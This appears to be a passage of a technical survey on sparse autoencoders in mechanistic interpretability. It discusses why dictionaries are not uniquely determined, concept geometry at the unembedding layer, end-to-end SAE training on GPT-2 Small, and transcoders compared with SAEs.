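The proof makes no assumption about $F$, so a more nonlinear network does not help single out a basis. Derivatives of $F$ don't help either, since they are evaluated at the same point in both cases. If the two reconstructions differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and $F$ never changes by more than $K$ times the change in its input, the outputs differ by at most $K\varepsilon$.

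On "lion", for example, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot h - 0.5)$ returns 0.5 for both the parent-plus-child and the merged dictionary. Replacing the SAE's reconstruction error with an error measured on the network's output therefore cannot by itself distinguish the two dictionaries. Any preference has to come from another term in the objective, usually sparsity, which favours the merged dictionary.

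There are two ways around the result. The first applies when the dictionaries do not reconstruct equally well. Suppose the parent has strength 1.4 and the child 0.6 on some token. The merged latent's best multiple is $1 \cdot (p + c)$, which misses the activation by $0.4p - 0.4c$. A network that reads $p$ then gets 1.0 instead of 1.4, while one that reads only the sum $p + c$ still gets exactly the right value, because the two errors cancel. The later computation is therefore relevant to the choice of dictionary in this case, since it determines whether merging changes what the network reads.

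The other way to distinguish the dictionaries is to use something besides the reconstruction. Deleting the second latent on "lion" leaves $p$ with the parent-plus-child dictionary and zero with the merged dictionary, and later layers can respond differently to these two vectors. Ablation tests and connection counts can therefore distinguish the dictionaries, but only because they treat latents as separate objects, which the network itself never does.

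### What an elementwise nonlinearity fixes

The hidden layer of an MLP differs from the residual stream because most changes of coordinates don't commute with its neuron-by-neuron nonlinearity. For example, if two neurons have inputs $(1, -1)$, ReLU gives $(1, 0)$. If we rotate the inputs by 90 degrees to $(1, 1)$, apply ReLU and rotate back, we get $(1, -1)$.

Only two kinds of basis change can be made before ReLU and undone after it. The first is renumbering the neurons. The second is multiplying a neuron's input by a positive number, which is undone by dividing its output by the same number. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2z)/2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. The definition of a canonical basis exempts exactly these two changes, order and scale.

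One can often even recover the neurons from the function that the layer computes. For a single hidden layer,

$$f(h) = \sum_i v_i\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the input weights and offset of neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is its output weight. The function is linear except where some neuron switches on. Neuron $i$ switches on along the flat surface $w_i \cdot h + b_i = 0$, and the slope of $f$ there jumps by $v_i w_i$. The position of the bend and the size of the jump reveal $w_i$ and $b_i$ up to scale. They leave some doubt about which side of the surface is the active one, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ bend in the same place and differ only by the linear function $z$.

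*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2020) extends this idea to several layers. The method recovers a network's weights from its outputs, up to the order and scale of the neurons, when every neuron leaves a visible bend in the output and the bends of neurons in adjacent layers cross. *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) proves that every architecture in which no layer is wider than the one before has networks whose function determines their weights up to order and scale, apart from degenerate alternatives.

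The conditions are restrictive. A neuron that never switches on has no effect on the function, and output weight can be shifted between two neurons with the same bend without changing the function. Most transformers violate Phuong and Lampert's width condition because their MLP layers are several times wider than the residual stream. Many also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. These still privilege the neurons, but arguments about bends no longer apply directly.

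Both theorems also need the function on whole regions of input space, and a dataset may not cover them. Compare two possible "lion" detectors:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c \cdot h) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}((p + c) \cdot h - 1).$$

Both detectors return 1 on "lion" and 0 on every other token. They differ at $h = c$, where the child appears without its parent, but this never occurs. No test on real text can therefore distinguish them, though inspecting the weights shows which one the network has.

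### Directions read and directions summed

For the residual stream, the weights $w_i$ are directions that an MLP layer reads. The network determines these directions once we fix the coordinates. A dictionary instead needs a set of directions that add up to $h$.

In two dimensions with two readers, there is a bridge between them. If the readers are $r_1$ and $r_2$, one can look for vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$ such that

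$$h = (r_1 \cdot h)\, d_1 + (r_2 \cdot h)\, d_2$$

for every $h$. Independent readers give exactly one solution. Readers $p$ and $c$ give the parent-plus-child dictionary $\{p, c\}$. Readers $p - c$ and $c$ give the merged dictionary $\{p, p + c\}$. So if the network really did have one neuron for "starts with L, except lion" and another for "lion", its weights would be evidence for the merged dictionary.

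The second "lion" detector reads the direction $p + c$. Together with a reader of $p$, it gives the dictionary $\{p - c, c\}$, which describes a plain L word as $(p - c) + c$ and "lion" as $(p - c) + 2c$, with two active latents each time. Hardly anyone would call $p - c$ and $c$ the network's features, although the network's detectors work perfectly well.

When there are more readers than dimensions, the solution is no longer unique. For example, a stream of $n$ dimensions with $4n$ readers in general position has infinitely many sets of $4n$ directions that satisfy the corresponding equation. Most readouts are also non-zero on any given token, so none of these sets has to give a sparse description. Choosing among them requires a further assumption, such as that each reader depends on only a few features.

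### Ten neurons and one direction

Even inside an MLP, where the neurons form a privileged basis, they need not be the variables that matter later. The opening section mentioned ten neurons that jointly approximate $x^2$. A concrete version uses the neurons

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - i/10), \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, 9,$$

for inputs $x$ between 0 and 1. The output weights are 0.1 for the first neuron and 0.2 for each of the others:

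$$x^2 \approx 0.1\,a_0 + 0.2\,(a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_9).$$

This sum joins the points of the parabola at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on with straight lines, and it is never off by more than 0.0025. The weights form the vector $u = (0.1, 0.2, \dots, 0.2)$, and the next layer receives only $u \cdot a$, where $a$ is the list of ten neuron values. Raising $a_1$ by 2 and lowering $a_2$ by 1 does not change the output, and there are nine independent directions like this.

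We can still identify the neurons from the function, because it bends at $0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 0.9$, where nine of them switch on. But nothing later in the network uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.4)$ on its own. The network passes on the approximation of $x^2$, which combines all ten neurons. So a set of units can be unique up to order and scale without being the model's features.

The statistics of the activations also pick out different directions. If $x$ is uniform on $[0, 1]$, the first neuron has about 270 times the variance of the last, but the last has twice the output weight. A method that selects high-variance directions would concentrate on the first few neurons.

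The output weights give $u$ directly here, but a realistic layer is harder. Suppose 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, each function uses ten neurons, and the layer writes its results to a stream of 10,000 dimensions. Function $k$ has a direction $u_k$ among the neurons and a direction $v_k$ in the stream, and the output matrix is

$$W = v_1 u_1^\top + v_2 u_2^\top + \dots = V U^\top,$$

where the columns of $V$ and $U$ are the $v_k$ and $u_k$. A researcher can read off which directions $W$ ignores, and there are at least 30,000 of them. Finding the individual $u_k$ is another matter, because $V U^\top = (VM)(UM^{-\top})^\top$ for every invertible matrix $M$. This is the freedom of the equivalent networks again, and it appears inside a single weight matrix. One can reduce it by using the fact that each $u_k$ involves only ten neurons, but that is again a sparsity assumption.

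Showing that a probe can read some variable from the neurons does not help either. Shi and colleagues review a result that suitable random one-layer MLPs already allow a linear probe to detect, with good accuracy, whether any given pair of features occurs together. Such a probe would succeed even though no later layer had learned to use that information.

### An inner product for concepts

The softmax leaves the angles between final activations undetermined, but an added principle could fix them. Park and colleagues propose that concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular. For example, language (English or French) can vary independently of gender (male or female), since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" supply all four combinations. The contrasts English/French and English/Russian can't vary independently, because a word cannot be French and Russian at once. Park and colleagues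 call an inner product, the rule that defines angles and lengths, "causal" if it makes every pair of independently variable concepts perpendicular.

With a causal inner product, the direction that one reads to measure a concept coincides with the direction that one adds to change it. To estimate it, Park and colleagues assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, independently variable concepts are uncorrelated. They then "whiten" the unembedding vectors:

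$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]).$$

This subtracts the average vector and rescales the space until the vectors vary equally in all directions. It amounts to choosing one $A$ from those the softmax permits.

The evidence for this particular choice is mixed. If the causal directions were special, they should help transfer representations from one language to another. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested this on 17 models and four language pairs and found no measurable improvement when the transformations it compared had the same spectrum (the amounts by which a transformation stretches different directions). Ordinary angles in trained models also carry some meaning. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) observes that unrelated concepts tend to be almost perpendicular in models such as LLaMA-2 even without whitening, although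 the training objective does not require this.

### Is a child's offset perpendicular to its parent?

A follow-up paper applies this geometry to parents and children. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, require that adding the vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird. An exact vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ of this kind has the same product with every animal word, and zero product with every other word once one has chosen the origin suitably. They prove that if such vectors exist,

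$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}.$$

The child's vector is then the parent's vector plus a perpendicular offset, just as the merged latent's direction is $p + c$. Park and colleagues recommend that interpretability methods use the parent and the offsets as their units, in effect the parent-plus-child dictionary, because the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" all share a large component and are hard to separate.

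They tested the prediction on Gemma-2B with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words. The remaining words' products with that vector were roughly as predicted, while those of random words were near zero. The pattern vanished when they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words.

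Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06 on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.2, so individual word pairs did shift. The calculation involves no text, because the effect on log-odds of adding a vector at the softmax depends only on that vector and the unembeddings. The result is therefore a measurement of the unembedding matrix.

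Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that random data produce similar geometry. They ran the same code on emotion words, on categories filled with unrelated objects, and on an untrained unembedding matrix, and reported the same perpendicular arrangement each time. They argue that if joy and sadness are perpendicular, the geometry doesn't capture that they are opposites.

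Their explanation is that whitening pushes the token vectors apart, and that in a space of 2,048 dimensions random vectors are almost perpendicular anyway, with cosines of about $1/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.02$. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* illustrates this with six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are exactly perpendicular. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". If we give the token vectors length one, the vector for "blegg" is the average $(\ell_a + \ell_b + \ell_c)/3$, and

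$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{lant}} - \ell_{\text{blegg}}) = \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 = 0.$$

The invented hierarchy passes the test. (The critique prints the sum of the three vectors instead of the average, which would give −2, but the average is what Park and colleagues' own scaling rule requires.)

The example works because the offset is perpendicular to the parent whenever the parent's vector has the same product with all of its words and the child's vector is an average over some of those words. The child's words only have to be a subset of the parent's, and their meanings don't matter.

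In a reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and described new baselines. When a randomly chosen category replaced the parent, the cosine between the "parent" and the offset was far from zero. This answers part of the objection, because high dimension alone would not produce a cosine near zero. If two vectors of equal length are perpendicular, the cosine between one of them and their difference is about −0.71. Park also pointed out that the emotion plot never used an estimate of the vector for joy. With one, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and their difference was 0.68.

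The subset explanation had more support. Shuffling the unembeddings turns every category into a random collection but keeps children inside their parents, and the offsets were still perpendicular. Park and colleagues then estimated each category's vector from its own random 70 per cent of words, so that a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. With this change, the offsets were no longer perpendicular for the shuffled unembeddings, with cosines around −0.2, but they remained perpendicular for the real ones.

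The last comparison is good evidence that real categories differ from random ones, but weaker evidence that a special mechanism encodes hierarchy. Animal words share a component in Gemma's unembedding matrix, so even animal words left out of the sample used to estimate the parent's vector line up with it. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a similar geometry from how often words appear near one another. In word2vec, an older method for learning word vectors, the leading directions of variation separate large branches of WordNet first and smaller ones later, and language models show the same pattern. On this account, the geometry need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions.

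Neither side's evidence favors one dictionary over the other. A shared animal component supports $p$ as a direction, but both dictionaries contain $p$. They differ in whether the child's latent adds $c$ or $p + c$, and the softmax returns the same probabilities for both. The perpendicular offset makes $c$ a convenient choice for the researcher, but doesn't show that the model uses $c$ as a unit. The method also applies only to the last layer, because it whitens with the unembedding matrix, and Park and colleagues leave open how to interpret the geometry of internal layers.

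## Training a dictionary on the network's output

The standard SAE objective penalises errors of the same size equally, whatever their direction in activation space. But after passing through the later layers, some of these errors change the network's predictions a great deal and others hardly at all. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) therefore train SAEs to preserve the network's predictions. They call a feature functionally important if it helps to explain the network's behaviour on the training distribution. They argue that a standard SAE can use much of its limited dictionary for features that don't help to explain this behaviour.

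### Three losses

In end-to-end training, the researcher first runs the network on some text and records the activation vector $h$ at the chosen layer and the output distribution $y$ over next tokens. The SAE turns $h$ into a reconstruction $\hat h$. The researcher then replaces $h$ with $\hat h$ and runs the remaining layers, with their weights frozen, to get a new distribution $\hat y$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. Training adjusts the SAE to reduce this divergence and a sparsity penalty. The gradient of the divergence passes back through the later layers to reach the SAE, so their computation influences the dictionary.

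Braun and colleagues compare three losses. The first is the standard SAE objective, which they call local because it involves a single layer. Its sparsity term is the L1 penalty $\varphi \sum_i z_i$, where the $z_i$ are the latent values and $\varphi$ sets the strength. The end-to-end loss keeps this term and replaces the reconstruction error with the divergence:

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \varphi \sum_i z_i.$$

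Nothing in this loss requires $\hat h$ to resemble $h$. The modified network could even reach the right predictions by a different route, for example by using a transformation in some later layer that normally serves another purpose. The third loss discourages this by also comparing the activation vectors at every later layer:

$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}} = L_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{N - l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{N-1} \lVert \hat h^{(k)} - h^{(k)} \rVert^2.$$

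Here $l$ is the layer with the SAE, $N$ is the number of layers, $h^{(k)}$ and $\hat h^{(k)}$ are the activation vectors at layer $k$ without and with the SAE, and $\beta$ weights the downstream terms. The sum starts at the next layer, so there is still no reconstruction term at layer $l$.

Researchers already used an SAE's effect on the network's loss to test its quality, so training on a closely related objective risks making that test less reliable, as Goodhart's law predicts. Braun and colleagues reply that an explanation is better if it accounts for more of the network's performance, so one should optimise for that directly. This is reasonable for the reconstruction as a whole, but the loss doesn't measure the quality of the individual latents, which are what a canonical basis consists of.

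### The experiment on GPT-2 Small

The main experiment used the residual stream entering layer 6 of GPT-2 Small (counting from 0), where activation vectors have 768 entries. Each SAE started with 46,080 latents and trained on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. Braun and colleagues then measured how much each SAE raised the network's cross-entropy loss, its error in predicting the next token. Without an SAE, this loss is 3.139. They examined in detail three SAEs that raised the loss by similar amounts.

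| SAE at layer 6 | L0 | Latents that fire at all | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end plus downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The local SAE needs roughly twice as many active latents per token for about the same predictive performance. When Braun and colleagues compared SAEs at equal L0, over a range from 50 to 300, the loss increase from both kinds of end-to-end training was less than 45 per cent of the increase from local training. The advantage is smaller at layer 10, where a local SAE with an L0 of 74.9 raised the loss by 0.202 and an end-to-end SAE with an L0 of 62.3 raised it by 0.131, about two thirds as much.

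End-to-end training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long as training a local SAE, because every step runs the rest of the network forwards and backwards. At layer 6 it took 11 hours and 20 minutes on one GPU, against 4 hours and 45 minutes for the local SAE. The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the better results, since neither a larger dictionary nor twice the training data noticeably improved the local SAEs.

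The NeurIPS 2024 version of Braun and colleagues' paper gives the same figures and adds a less favourable test. They measured how well each SAE preserved the network's preference for the correct verb form, using 1,000 examples of each of four kinds of sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers like does". No type of SAE did best across tasks and layers. When they kept only the most influential latents, the purely end-to-end SAE needed comparatively few, but the version with downstream terms did about as well as the local one. They conclude that end-to-end training has no obvious benefit on these tasks.

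A language model also wrote descriptions of about 200 latents from each SAE, and a second model used the descriptions to predict when the latents fire. At similar L0, the local SAEs and those with downstream terms scored equally well. At a similar increase in loss, the SAEs with downstream terms scored better at layers 2 and 6. Such scores are weak evidence of what the network uses. Shi and colleagues cite a result that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points nearly match fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations.

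### The same output by different paths

If the network's output determined a single dictionary, two training runs with the same loss should find it. Braun and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs with different random seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the sample of text. They then matched each decoder direction in one SAE with the most similar direction in the other. The local SAEs learned similar directions from both seeds. The purely end-to-end SAEs learned quite different directions from each seed, although their sparsity and effect on the loss hardly changed.

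The purely end-to-end SAE also left the activation vectors at every later layer much further from their original values than the local SAE did, even though the two raised the final loss by the same amount. Part of this difference was in length. Excluding the first token of each text, which has unusually large activations, the end-to-end SAE's reconstructions at layer 6 had on average only 31 per cent of the original length, compared with 92 per cent for the local SAE. GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer, which removes much of that difference before it can affect the computation. When Braun and colleagues normalised the vectors before comparing them, the end-to-end SAEs' vectors were much closer to the originals, but the order of the three types of SAE stayed broadly the same.

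A single loss can have several solutions. Suppose, for example, that a network stores the same fact along two perpendicular unit directions, $u$ and $v$, so that $h = u + v$ whenever the fact holds. The next layer computes $u \cdot h$ and $v \cdot h$, and the output depends only on the larger of the two.

| Reconstruction | Next layer | Output | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u + v$ | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
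| $u$ | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| $v$ | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

All three reconstructions give the right output, but the faithful one, $u + v$, has the highest L1 penalty. An end-to-end SAE therefore drops one copy of the fact, and the random seed can determine which. Adding a downstream term to the loss gives a squared error of 1 in the second and third rows. If the term's weight is large enough to offset the 0.41 reduction in the L1 penalty, $u + v$ is again the only solution.

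Braun and colleagues found much the same in GPT-2. With downstream terms in the loss, SAEs from different seeds learned similar directions, and their errors at later layers were extremely close to those of the local SAE. But adding these terms raised L0 from 27.5 to 36.8.

Some of this stability probably comes from reconstructing the activations indirectly. The residual stream is a running sum, so $h^{(k)}$ contains $h$ plus whatever the layers in between added. An SAE trained to match $h^{(k)}$ is therefore pushed to preserve most of $h$, whether or not the output depends on it. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the downstream terms may encourage the SAE to learn functionally less important features.

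Agreement between seeds does not settle which dictionary is canonical. Braun and colleagues compared the dictionary trained with downstream terms to the one trained with the local loss. Many directions in the first had a close counterpart in the second, but another group had none. Each loss gives much the same dictionary from one seed to the next, yet the two dictionaries partly disagree, so at most one of them can be canonical.

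### The parent and its child under an output loss

All three losses are lower for the merged dictionary in the "lion" example. Both dictionaries reconstruct exactly, so the divergence and the downstream errors are zero for both, and only the L1 penalty differs. It is lower for the merged dictionary by about $0.03\,\varphi$ under each loss. An output loss also creates no barrier between the two dictionaries. Reconstruction is exact at every step of the path that Chanin and colleagues used in their proof, so no error term offsets the fall in the L1 penalty towards absorption.

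Output training makes a difference when the dictionary is too small to represent every feature in the data. Suppose the parent "starts with L" again occurs on 20 per cent of tokens, but now has two children, each occurring on 5 per cent. "Lion" has the activation vector $p + c$, and "London" has $p + 0.5e$, where $e$ is a third perpendicular unit vector. The remaining 10 per cent are plain L words with $h = p$. The dictionary has only two latents, so it can keep one child but must represent the other as a plain L word.

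The child with the smaller vector matters more to the predictions. On "London", the network gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.5 if the reconstruction omits $0.5e$. (Assume for simplicity that there is only one other possible token.) On "lion", omitting $c$ lowers the probability only from 0.55 to 0.5. The KL divergence, computed as $\sum y \ln(y/\hat y)$, is 0.37 in the first case and 0.005 in the second. Averaged over all tokens, the costs are:

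| Child kept | Squared error | KL divergence | L1, parent-plus-child | L1, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 0.0125 | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| London | 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.225 | 0.206 |

With a small penalty, a local SAE keeps "lion", because the vector $c$ is longer and omitting it causes four times the squared error. An end-to-end SAE keeps "London", because omitting "London" increases the KL divergence over 70 times as much as omitting "lion". So the later computation determines which distinction the SAE keeps. But whichever child it keeps, the merged dictionary has the lower penalty and the same output. The end-to-end SAE therefore has one latent for "London" and another for "starts with L, except London".

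Training a dictionary on an output loss can discard a real distinction in the activations, as it does in GPT-2. At layer 10, one direction accounts for more of the variance in the activations than any other, mainly because the first token of each text has a very large component along it. The SAE with downstream terms reproduced this component almost perfectly at the first token (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly at later tokens (0.262). Braun and colleagues then replaced the component at all later tokens with values taken from other texts. This changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than the same replacement did for any of the other 29 leading directions of variance. One region of a two-dimensional map of both SAEs' latents held 593 latents of the local SAE, all pointing partly away from this direction, and only two of the SAE with downstream terms.

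The same kind of map suggests that training on the network's output also changes which latents split. At layer 6, latents from the SAE with downstream terms fired on "by" or "from" in many contexts, while the local SAE had separate latents for phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "killed by". The reverse was true for the marker that separates documents. One region of the map, made up mostly of latents for that marker, had 48 latents from the SAE with downstream terms and two from the local SAE.

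### When the later layers need both strengths

When the parent's strength $a$ and the child's strength $b$ vary independently, merging lowers a local SAE's loss only if the penalty per active latent exceeds the variance $s^2$ of the strengths, as calculated earlier. If the strengths have a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold is 0.04.

Under an output loss, the threshold depends on how the later layers use the two strengths. If the predictions depend only on the sum $a + b$, merging does not harm them and lowers the total loss at any positive penalty. If the later layers instead use $a$ and $b$ separately, and each unit of squared error in either adds $w$ to the KL divergence, merging raises the divergence by $w s^2$ on average. For $w = 5$ the threshold rises to 0.2, so an end-to-end SAE would keep the parent-plus-child dictionary at penalties where a local SAE would merge.

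Output training can therefore either protect a parent latent from absorption or remove the little protection it had. It protects the latent only where later layers need both strengths, and even then a large enough sparsity penalty overrides that protection.

### Orthogonality as evidence about splitting

Dictionaries trained on the network's output have directions that are closer to perpendicular than those of a local SAE. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and the most similar other direction in the same dictionary. At layer 6, the average was 0.04 higher for the local SAE than for the SAE trained with downstream terms, and 0.166 higher than for the purely end-to-end SAE. They treat this similarity as a proxy for feature splitting, because the pieces of a split feature usually point in similar directions.

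The lower similarity does not by itself show that there is less absorption. Less absorption can lower the similarity, since the parent-plus-child dictionary has a cosine of 0 between its two directions, compared with 0.71 for the merged one. But a dictionary also becomes more orthogonal when it drops the child, which an output loss encourages if the child hardly affects the predictions. Absorption also need not produce a high similarity. In the "short" case, the absorbing latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the parent's direction, so it would barely affect an average over thousands of latents.

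The proxy also may not track splitting reliably. Within each type of SAE, dictionaries with fewer live latents tended to have higher similarities. This surprised Braun and colleagues, and it is hard to explain if the proxy mainly tracks splitting. The purely end-to-end SAEs were the most orthogonal in almost all cases, and they were also the ones that changed from seed to seed.

### A short finetune

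Much of the gain in predictive performance doesn't require training on the output from the start. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction error as usual and added an output loss only for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5 and 10 per cent of a typical training run. The loss for this last stage is

$$\tfrac12\left(\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y)\right),$$

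plus any sparsity penalty, with $\alpha$ reset for every batch so that the two terms are equally large. The finetune closed 20 to 50 per cent of the gap in cross-entropy loss between the network with the SAE and the original network.

Karvonen compared this with SAEs trained on both terms throughout. He also calls these SAEs end-to-end, but their loss differs from both end-to-end losses above because it includes a reconstruction term at the SAE's own layer and none at later layers. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the finetuned SAEs did as well or better with 40, 80 or 160 active latents per token and worse with 20. They took about half as long to train.

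Very small changes to the SAE produced much of the improvement. A rank-2 correction, which can change each weight matrix along only two independent directions, produced more than half of it. Placing a small linear map or a small MLP after the SAE produced about 60 per cent of the improvement, but adding one to a finetuned SAE helped little. Karvonen infers that SAEs trained on reconstruction share a simple, easily corrected source of error. If so, a better score on the output is weak evidence that an SAE has learned different features, since most of the gain may come from a minor adjustment to the features it already had.

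Training on both terms throughout seems to change the latents more. Karvonen scored his SAEs with *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of benchmarks that includes a first-letter test for absorption adapted from Chanin and colleagues. The SAEs trained on both terms throughout scored notably worse on absorption than those that began with reconstruction alone, although their cross-entropy losses were similar. These scores provide no evidence that training on the output fixes absorption.

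It is unclear why the scores are lower. A weaker requirement to reproduce both strengths, as in the calculation above, could contribute, but Karvonen did not test this. He suspects that correlated tokens within a batch cause some of the declines on other benchmarks, because an output loss requires whole passages of text instead of shuffled activations. But all the SAEs in this comparison saw the same text in the same order, and the scores changed little when he increased the finetuning batch size from 2 to 32 passages. He also raises the possibility that the network's real features are entangled, and that the benchmark penalises end-to-end SAEs for representing them more faithfully. A test for unbroken first-letter latents does assume that such latents are the right ones.

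### Other targets near the output

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) takes the idea of an output target further by describing an SAE that compresses one step of a model's written reasoning into a sparse vector. Its loss is the cross-entropy of the actual words of that step, given the preceding text and the sparse vector, plus a sparsity penalty. Because the target is text, encoding a variable that the model uses internally but that isn't reflected in the wording does not lower the loss.

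In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) apply an output loss only at the last layer and work backwards from there. They train the dictionary at each earlier layer to predict which latents will be active at the next layer, and how strongly. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as for an ordinary SAE and well under half as long as for an end-to-end SAE. Across eight language models, latents in adjacent layers corresponded more closely under this method than under any of the seven others they compared, although they note that their measures of correspondence partly overlap with the training objective.

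The method's sparse targets do not help with the choice between the two "lion" dictionaries. The method decodes a layer's latents into a predicted activation vector for the next layer, then passes that vector through the next layer's encoder, so two dictionaries that decode to the same vector have the same loss. The final stage of training also allows only 32 active latents per token, so merging on "lion" frees one of them for something else.

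## Transcoders: modelling what a layer computes

An output loss measures only how a reconstruction affects the network's final prediction, so it doesn't distinguish between reconstructions that lead to the same prediction through different intermediate computations. A transcoder is instead a sparse dictionary model trained to predict a single layer's output from that layer's input, so its latents have to approximate the layer's computation. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed transcoders for MLP layers and used them to trace how information passes from layer to layer.

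### Inputs, latents and predicted outputs

Let $x$ be the vector that an MLP layer takes as input, which is the activation vector $h$ after normalisation. The transcoder computes

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x).$$

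A transcoder is trained like an SAE, except that it predicts the MLP layer's output instead of reconstructing its own input. Each latent has an encoder direction in the layer's input space, which describes what the latent responds to in $h$, and a decoder direction in the layer's output space, which is what the latent adds to the residual stream. The MLP layer is one of the computations that use $h$, so the encoder directions are a hypothesis about what this layer uses from $h$.

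Transcoders also simplify the connections between layers. Suppose latent $i$ in an early transcoder has the value $z_i$ and the decoder direction $d_i$, and latent $j$ in a later transcoder has the encoder direction $e_j$. The early latent adds $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream, where it remains as later layers add their own outputs. Its direct contribution to the input of latent $j$ is therefore

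$$(z_i\, d_i) \cdot e_j = z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

The value $z_i$ depends on the text, but $d_i \cdot e_j$ depends only on the weights. If it is 0.5, each unit of the early latent's value adds 0.5 to the later latent's input. Normalisation rescales this contribution by a factor that varies between tokens, which circuit-tracing methods usually hold fixed. When the effect travels to another token through an attention head, the head's attention score also multiplies it.

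SAEs don't give such fixed connections across an MLP layer. The effect of an SAE latent before the layer on one after it passes through thousands of neurons, and each neuron's response depends on everything else in the input, so an effect measured on one text may be different on the next. With a transcoder, researchers can sometimes work out what a latent does without looking at any text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder direction of one latent in GPT-2 Small by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest scores went to word endings such as "kowski" and "chenko", which suggests that the latent responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

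But these fixed connections belong to the transcoder. They describe the original layer only if the transcoder computes its outputs the same way the layer does, and a low prediction error does not guarantee that.

Two variants are common. A skip transcoder adds a term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to the prediction, so the latents don't have to account for the linear part of the layer's function. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads at one layer and writes to the outputs of that layer and later ones.

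### Comparisons with SAEs

To compare interpretability, Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random latents from a transcoder for the language model Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the same layer's inputs. They judged each latent by the texts that activated it most strongly, without knowing whether it came from the transcoder or the SAE. They found an interpretable pattern in 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents, a small difference. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also did at least as well as SAEs at preserving the network's predictions for a given sparsity. But the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for the SAEs, so the SAEs may have been at a disadvantage.

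A later comparison by Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) favoured transcoders more clearly. According to the summary in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025), both ordinary and skip transcoders had higher average interpretability scores than SAEs. Transcoders sometimes had a larger reconstruction error, but adding a skip connection fixed this.

As with the end-to-end SAEs, such scores are weak evidence of what the network uses. Quirke and colleagues tested this by sorting latents into groups by score, with about the same number of activations in each group, and deleting one group at a time. Each deletion had nearly the same effect on the network's loss, except for two groups with very high scores.

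In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) found that transcoders matched or slightly outperformed SAEs in the trade-off between sparsity and error. They trained both on the MLP layers of FLUX.1 [schnell], a diffusion model that turns noise into an image in several steps. The SAEs reconstructed the MLP's output from itself, while the transcoders predicted it from the MLP's input. At three depths in the network, they trained three transcoders and three SAEs for the text and the same number for the image, all with the same architecture and training setup. They wanted transcoders for tracing connections, so they only needed to check that they were no less accurate than SAEs. The result gives little support to the idea that modelling the computation finds better units. The comparison could not test that idea directly, because nobody knows FLUX's true units.

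### A language model with known neurons

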